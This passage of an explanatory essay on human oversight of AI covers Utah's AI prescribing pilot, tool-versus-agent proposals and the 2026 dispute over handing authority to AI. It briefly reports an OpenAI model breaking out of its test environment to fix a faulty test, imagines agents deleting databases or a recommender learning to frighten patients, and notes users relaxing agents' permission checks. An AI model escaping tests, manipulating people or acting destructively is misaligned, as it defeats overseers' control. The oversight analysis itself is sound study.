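The chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases falls to 5% when the error rate p is about 3%. A clean record over 100 cases therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n cases without a failure. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, Nolla would need about 3,000 clean cases. If the true rate is one in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that no errors occur in the first 100 patients.

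A hundred cases are still useful for finding common faults. If one prescription in 20 were seriously wrong, the chance of missing every such error would be only 0.6%. A hundred cases can also test practical matters, such as whether patients can take usable pictures. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand and described the pilot as "just a chance to do it live". A test of that size could reveal much rarer errors, provided somebody knew the right answer in each case.

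The hard stops are more difficult to test. To advance, the AI must not have missed any, but how much that shows depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If only five of the first 100 patients are pregnant or breastfeeding and the software stops all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients. The physicians can't help much, because they rely on the same questionnaire and a face scan doesn't show a pregnancy.

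Nolla also needs physicians to agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions. With 100 decisions, luck plays a large part. An AI with a long-run agreement rate of 93% has a 29% chance of passing, and one with a rate of exactly 95% has a 38% chance of failing. The office's description refers to "hundreds of cases", which would make the result more reliable, but the first stage has only 100 patients.

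Agreement isn't the same as being right, either. In the heart-sound experiment, participants followed wrong advice 42% of the time when the AI had broken down. If a physician accepted the same share of wrong prescriptions and all the right ones, an AI that was wrong in 8% of cases would reach

92% + 0.42 × 8% ≈ 95%

agreement and pass. Requiring both physicians to agree would lower this to about 93%, but only if their lapses were unrelated. The two review independently of each other, but they are reviewing the AI's prescription. A better test would have each physician examine the patient's pictures and answers first and choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

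Even then, 95% means little unless we know how often two physicians agree with each other. The State of Utah makes this comparison in slides on an earlier pilot, in which an AI made by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with one another, and most of its errors were overly cautious.

The later stages also risk a sudden surge in physicians' workload. A severe side effect must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and the AI then returns to full human review. This rule is good because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But if the app were issuing 5,000 prescriptions a month by then, physicians would have 5,000 to review instead of 500, or 10,000 reviews if each prescription needed two physicians. Unless the company keeps doctors in reserve, patients will have to wait or doctors will rush their reviews.

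### Whose name is on the prescription

Every prescription in the pilot is issued under the licence of a physician, the "prescriber of record", including the roughly nine in ten in the third stage that no physician examines. According to the state, this gives a named professional a reason to insist on a safe system. The physician has some control over the AI if they set its protocol, see its error rates and can withdraw their name, but very little if they only lend their licence.

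Utah makes the company share the risk with the physician. The company must insure itself against harm caused by the AI or set money aside to cover it. Its terms of use can't broadly disclaim liability, and patients keep their right to sue.

Utah's authority to permit this is also disputed. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's prescription renewals, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

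### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some prohibited decisions made solely by software, some required that officials be free to overrule the software, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require, because they defer to the software when it is wrong and often overrule it when it is right.

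If so, the rules do harm in two ways. They legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt software that nobody would allow to decide alone and reassure the public that an official will catch its mistakes. They also shift blame to the official who clicked "accept", although managers chose the software, set the workload and decided what the screen would show.

Much of the recent evidence supports Green's premise. Professional testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands from a coding agent, and doctors accepted false diagnoses. McClune adds a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers to train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

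The crash in Tempe is an example of shifted blame. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had halved the crew and switched off the car's own emergency braking. The driver had been streaming a television show and was partly at fault, but she had the least power over the system's design and was the only one to face a criminal court. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

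The legitimising effect is harder to prove, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the rule, but it could plausibly happen in Utah. Fadul told ASCO AI in Oncology that people rightly fear medical AI "that nobody can control" and that the pilot "was built to be the opposite". A patient who hears this may not realise that after the first two stages a physician reviews only one prescription in ten.

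### Rules that test the overseer

One reply to Green is that a rule can require proof that the oversight works. Green largely agrees. He proposes that an agency should have to show why it needs an algorithm, support its plans for human oversight with evidence, and submit both to public review before it starts using the algorithm. The disagreement is about whether governments will write and enforce such rules.

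Testing people and AI tools together seems feasible. Sweden's mammography trial tested radiologists and software together on more than 100,000 women and produced results that a regulator could use. Warnings next to ChatGPT's individual answers raised doctors' scores, so oversight can improve when somebody measures it.

In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending Utah's renewal pilot and complained about how late it had learned of the agreement with Doctronic, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied by defending the pilot as a controlled test.

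The state didn't suspend the pilot, but it now requires more evidence. Doctronic could originally apply to let its AI work without prior review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it needs 250 in each group of medicines. By the rule of three, 250 cases without an error rule out error rates above 1.2% with 95% confidence. Under the old rule, that limit applied only to the average over all the medicines, so a rarely prescribed group could have skipped prior review with almost no cases of its own. The state has also removed two drugs from the list and started an independent evaluation. The board set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office to discuss new proposals, including Nolla's.

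None of the three rules explicitly requires anyone to measure how many of the machine's errors the overseer catches. Article 14 comes closest, because it requires that AI systems can be "effectively" overseen, but it won't apply for at least another year. The directive requires tests of the weapon and training for the operator. Utah counts how often physicians agree with the AI, but that rate can be high even when they aren't paying attention.

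Utah could cheaply measure how often physicians miss the AI's mistakes by planting errors, a method Mitchell and colleagues propose for AI agents. The state could mix 20 deliberately wrong prescriptions into the first 100, such as a cream for a patient whose answers show an allergy to it. If the physicians rejected all 20, the state could be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 14% of such errors. If they approved eight, it would know that their agreement with the AI was poor evidence that a prescription was right. No patient would be at risk, because in the first stage nothing reaches a pharmacy without the physicians' approval, and the state could withdraw the planted prescriptions as soon as the physicians had answered.

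## Proposals to build AI as a tool and not as an independent agent

The physicians in Utah supervise an AI system that already exists. A more radical way to keep control is to restrict companies to building AI that only produces answers and plans, so that people take every action that follows from them.

### A map that doesn't drive

The best-known argument for building AI as a tool predates modern chatbots by a decade. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group that hoped to make AI safe by giving it the right goals. He asked why an AI needed goals at all. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, which he can follow, change or ignore.

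He reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to the second step of a two-step program:

Tool: calculate which action A would most increase P, given the data D. Then show the user A, its likely effects and some alternatives.

Agent: calculate which action A would most increase P, given the data D. Then carry out A.

This meaning of "tool" is stricter than the usual one, which also covers a coding agent as long as a person can direct and stop it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from a tool in the stricter sense, because neither step is an instruction to bring anything about in the world. If the tool needed more data, it could propose how to collect them, and people could gradually stop reviewing such proposals as the steps proved reliable.

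The weakness of this proposal is that anyone can turn a tool that shows a plan into an agent that carries it out. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post said he does this routinely. He writes a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, another reader imagined a tool that works out how to achieve peace on earth and displays "press Enter". In this scenario, someone presses Enter, and two years later only crickets are left. That person was in the loop but approved a plan without understanding it.

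*Tools want to become agents* raises the less obvious problem that a tool may advise people to use it as an agent. Suppose a hospital asks a tool for the best way to shorten its waiting list with the resources it has. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it run the bookings, which would make it an agent.

### Many bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extended the idea from single programs to the whole of AI. He argued that superintelligence could consist of many services, each with a bounded task such as translation or engineering design, rather than one mind-like agent. One of these services could develop new ones, and agents would be one product among others. People could also guide and monitor AI research without taking part in its fastest steps, so their oversight need not slow it down.

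Even a service that only gives advice can go wrong, depending on how its developers train it. Suppose they reward an AI that recommends treatments according to how much patients benefit afterwards. On average, a recommendation then earns

chance that the patient accepts × benefit of the treatment.

In an invented example, treatment A has a benefit of 10 and half of patients accept it after an honest description, so it scores 5. Treatment B has a benefit of only 8, but 90% accept it after a frightening description, so it scores 7.2. Training would favour the worse treatment and the frightening description. Drexler proposes optimising instead for the result assuming that the patient takes the treatment. A then scores 10 and B scores 8, however they are described. He concedes that competition may still favour AI systems that tell people what they like to hear.

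Drexler pictured many specialised systems, but a single general model can now translate, summarise and write software. This weakens his proposal, because a company that owns such a model can turn it into a general agent with little extra work. He was more accurate in arguing that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. In Anthropic's study, for example, users of Claude Code still made most of the planning decisions.

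### Cameras, cars and teammates

Karnofsky's tool keeps people in control by doing less. Shneiderman thinks a machine can do a great deal and still leave people in control. He replaces the single scale of automation with a two-axis chart, in which automation increases from left to right and human control from bottom to top. A bicycle belongs at the top left, because the rider does everything. An airbag belongs at the bottom right, because nobody could decide to inflate it in time.

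A digital camera belongs at the top right, with high automation and high human control. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand, while the photographer chooses the subject, the framing and the moment. A driverless taxi is as highly automated, but its level of human control depends on whose control we mean. The passenger chooses the destination and can end the ride, but has no say in how the car passes a cyclist. Waymo has more control, since it can change the software or suspend the service. The San Francisco dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone to Waymo's hotline had almost no control.

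The camera shows that high automation and high control are compatible, but it is an easy case because the photographer has only a few decisions to make, sees the result at once, and can delete a bad picture. An agent that sends messages or changes a database combines high automation with high control only if its user can also see and reverse its mistakes.

Shneiderman also objects to calling machines "teammates". In his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that the word encourages designers to make machines imitate people instead of using them for what they do better, such as searching huge databases or sensing what people can't. It also blurs responsibility, because a machine can't answer for a mistake as a human colleague can. He would rather designers built powerful tools, remotely operated devices and control rooms.

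The opposing case starts with what people need from a machine that works by itself for long periods. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) argues that such a machine, like a good colleague, has to be predictable, accept redirection, keep its model of the situation consistent with the person's, and signal in time when it can't continue. Designers who think of the machine as a simple tool like a hammer may leave these abilities out. The trial in which doctors and GPT-4 assessed a case separately and then compared answers also suggests that using AI for a second opinion can help.

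Both sides can be right, because a designer can build in this coordination without pretending that the machine shares responsibility. In the same trial, the AI's list of diagnoses became more like the doctor's, so a doctor who thought of the AI as an independent colleague would have given its agreement too much weight.

### What Aguirre and Bengio would allow

Two proposals in 2025 made the preference for tools more concrete. One was *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. It warns that on the present course people will "lose (or cede) control" to AI. Aguirre objects to combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, though any of them can be acceptable without the others. His proposal would permit software that predicts the shapes of proteins, which is highly intelligent but narrow; a general assistant that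 needs constant supervision; and a driverless car, which is autonomous but can only drive. It would forbid a system that matched or exceeded the best people on all three properties.

Autonomy is the easiest of the three to add, since a few lines of software can feed a model's output back into it and connect it to an email account. An inspector could hardly police that, but large data centres are hard to hide, so Aguirre wants to cap the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI. He also wants developers of the riskiest systems to be strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. No major government has imposed a cap on computing power, and one would also stop some harmless models. Companies could gradually do more within the cap as algorithms improved.

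*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data. The other uses those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect the uncertainty. Developers usually train chatbots to imitate people's writing and then to please their users. A Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence such as "this drug is safe" as something a person wrote, perhaps because a company paid them to, and estimate separately whether it is true.

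The Scientist AI design would permit forecasts, explanations and suggestions for experiments, but give the system no goals to pursue and no way to act on its answers. The design doesn't prevent someone else from writing software that acts on those answers automatically. A program that repeatedly sent the system the question "which step would most increase my profits?" and carried out each answer would be an agent with a Scientist AI inside it.

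Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes serious harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. The limit would have to depend on how many actions the agent takes. If an agent takes a million actions and the guardrail allows any with up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, up to 100 harmful actions could be expected even if every estimate were correct.

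Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design. Claude Code's checker is the closest thing in everyday use, but it is an ordinary AI model without the calibrated probabilities Bengio wants. The checker has also made it easier to let agents work unsupervised.

### Why competition favours agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, argues that such proposals are unstable because people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. The essay gives two reasons for this.

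One reason is economic, since customers mostly want the result and not advice on how to get it. Branwen points out that people who use Google Maps want to be at their destination without driving, and that nobody wants good directions for their own sake. Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google Maps, now sells driverless rides.

A person in the loop also limits the speed of the whole process. If the person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes k times faster, the job as a whole becomes

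1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

times faster, which is never more than 1/h. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, 10 of them for a person's checks. Removing the person would save only 10% of the time. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the job takes 9 + 10 = 19 minutes, and removing the person would save more than half. The better the machine gets, the more its owner gains by dropping the checks.

Human involvement also does not always improve quality. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. Human players at first chose most of the moves, and later won games by choosing among the moves their programs suggested. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their opponents made human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined also suggest that adding a person does not always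 help.

The other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose an AI has to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a glue fails. If the test temperatures are chosen at random, it needs roughly a hundred tests to get within about a degree. If it can choose each temperature based on the last result, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only seven tests, since 2⁷ = 128. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman only by playing against itself.

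Branwen's argument about learning proves less than the one about economics. A technician could run all seven glue tests on the AI's suggestion, which is how Karnofsky wanted tools to collect data. AlphaGo did have to make more choices than people could have approved one by one, millions of them, but they were moves in a simulated game and couldn't hurt anyone. The argument shows that developers benefit from letting an AI make many choices during training. It doesn't show that the finished product should act without human approval, for example when spending money.

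*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AI behaves more like an agent as developers train it to be more effective. It cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. On this view, a company that decides to sell a docile tool won't necessarily be able to build one.

Branwen also offers a short proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can always choose only to give advice, so it can match any tool. This holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, as Branwen acknowledges, and learning this can take a lot of resources. An agent that hasn't learned it can be worse than a tool, for example by occasionally deleting a customer database that the tool has no ability to delete.

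Events in 2026 mostly support the economic argument. Developers adopted coding agents quickly, and most Claude Code users turned off or relaxed its permission checks. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Even Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him.

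### What could hold agents back

Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them will remain. The delay can last a long time. In surgery, for example, most of the robots cleared by the FDA still only copy the surgeon's movements, partly because autonomous surgery is technically difficult and partly because the regulator wants evidence before it allows a robot to operate on its own.

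Liability can favour tools over agents by making companies pay for the damage their AI causes. Suppose an agent does a job for $5 less than a person using a tool, but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100,000 of damage, which is an expected $10 per job. If other people bear that cost, the company saves $5 by choosing the agent. If the company has to pay, the agent costs it $5 more on average than the tool, so competition favours the tool. Liability works well for deleted databases and damaged cars, but badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company many times over, because the company can't lose more than it owns.

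Tools may also be enough for much of what people most want from AI. The software in the Swedish mammography trial only scored and marked images, yet it cut radiologists' readings by nearly half. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a text that mathematicians could check at their own pace. Neither result required a system that could act in the world without permission. But nobody has measured how much of the demand for AI such tools could meet, and the spread of coding agents suggests that they would fall well short of meeting all of it.

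A policy that allowed only tools would therefore need enforcement, which would be most expensive where agents save the most work. Such a policy is more realistic for actions that cause permanent harm, because customers themselves have reason to want a person to approve those. Recent incidents may make voters more willing to bear the cost. In October, a hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

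### The dispute of November 2026

The lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson addressed whether people should eventually let AI run society. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that much of the industry expects this to happen. He called it a consensus not "because people agree it is good" but because they think it is inevitable. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who said that a future under a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he couldn't see any other.

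*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Their reasoning resembles the case for driverless cars. They think that once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over authority would be irrational or even unethical. The article relied on unnamed sources but also quoted public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, he said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

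Rival executives had already spoken against such a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI do a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, on which his view was "mixed". He thought more autonomy would save many lives, but that some uses might have to slow down or stop, such as AI building the next generation of AI with too little supervision.

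*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive also accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products". The criticism is fair, since OpenAI builds agents too, but it applies equally to Anthropic's own statements about human control. He and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also disagree less than the headlines suggested. Altman had also called a gradual handover of control to AI a "terrible idea" earlier that month, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

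Axios stood by its report, and Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) considers it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Most of the remarks that Axios quoted fit Amodei's distinction, because they concern particular jobs. The remark that fits least well comes from a 2024 essay in which he described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources to people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he didn't recommend such an economy.

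The distinction between a tool and an independent agent is useful but can break down gradually. Suppose a government lets AI decide applications for disability benefits. Each decision is a task with a beginning and an end. But over ten million decisions, the software's interpretation of a vague word such as "severe" determines who receives support, although no parliament voted for it. People still govern if officials can find out and change how the software applies the word, and reopen the cases it got wrong. Otherwise, they have handed part of the government's authority to the software without deciding to.

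Five days after the Axios report, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

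To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−average of ln p).

A language model that always gave the right word a 1 in 20 chance would have a perplexity of 20, and a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity. Setting a minimum perplexity would restrict only intelligence, one of the three properties in Aguirre's proposal. It would not prevent someone from giving the model a browser, a credit card and permission to act alone, because these don't change its perplexity.
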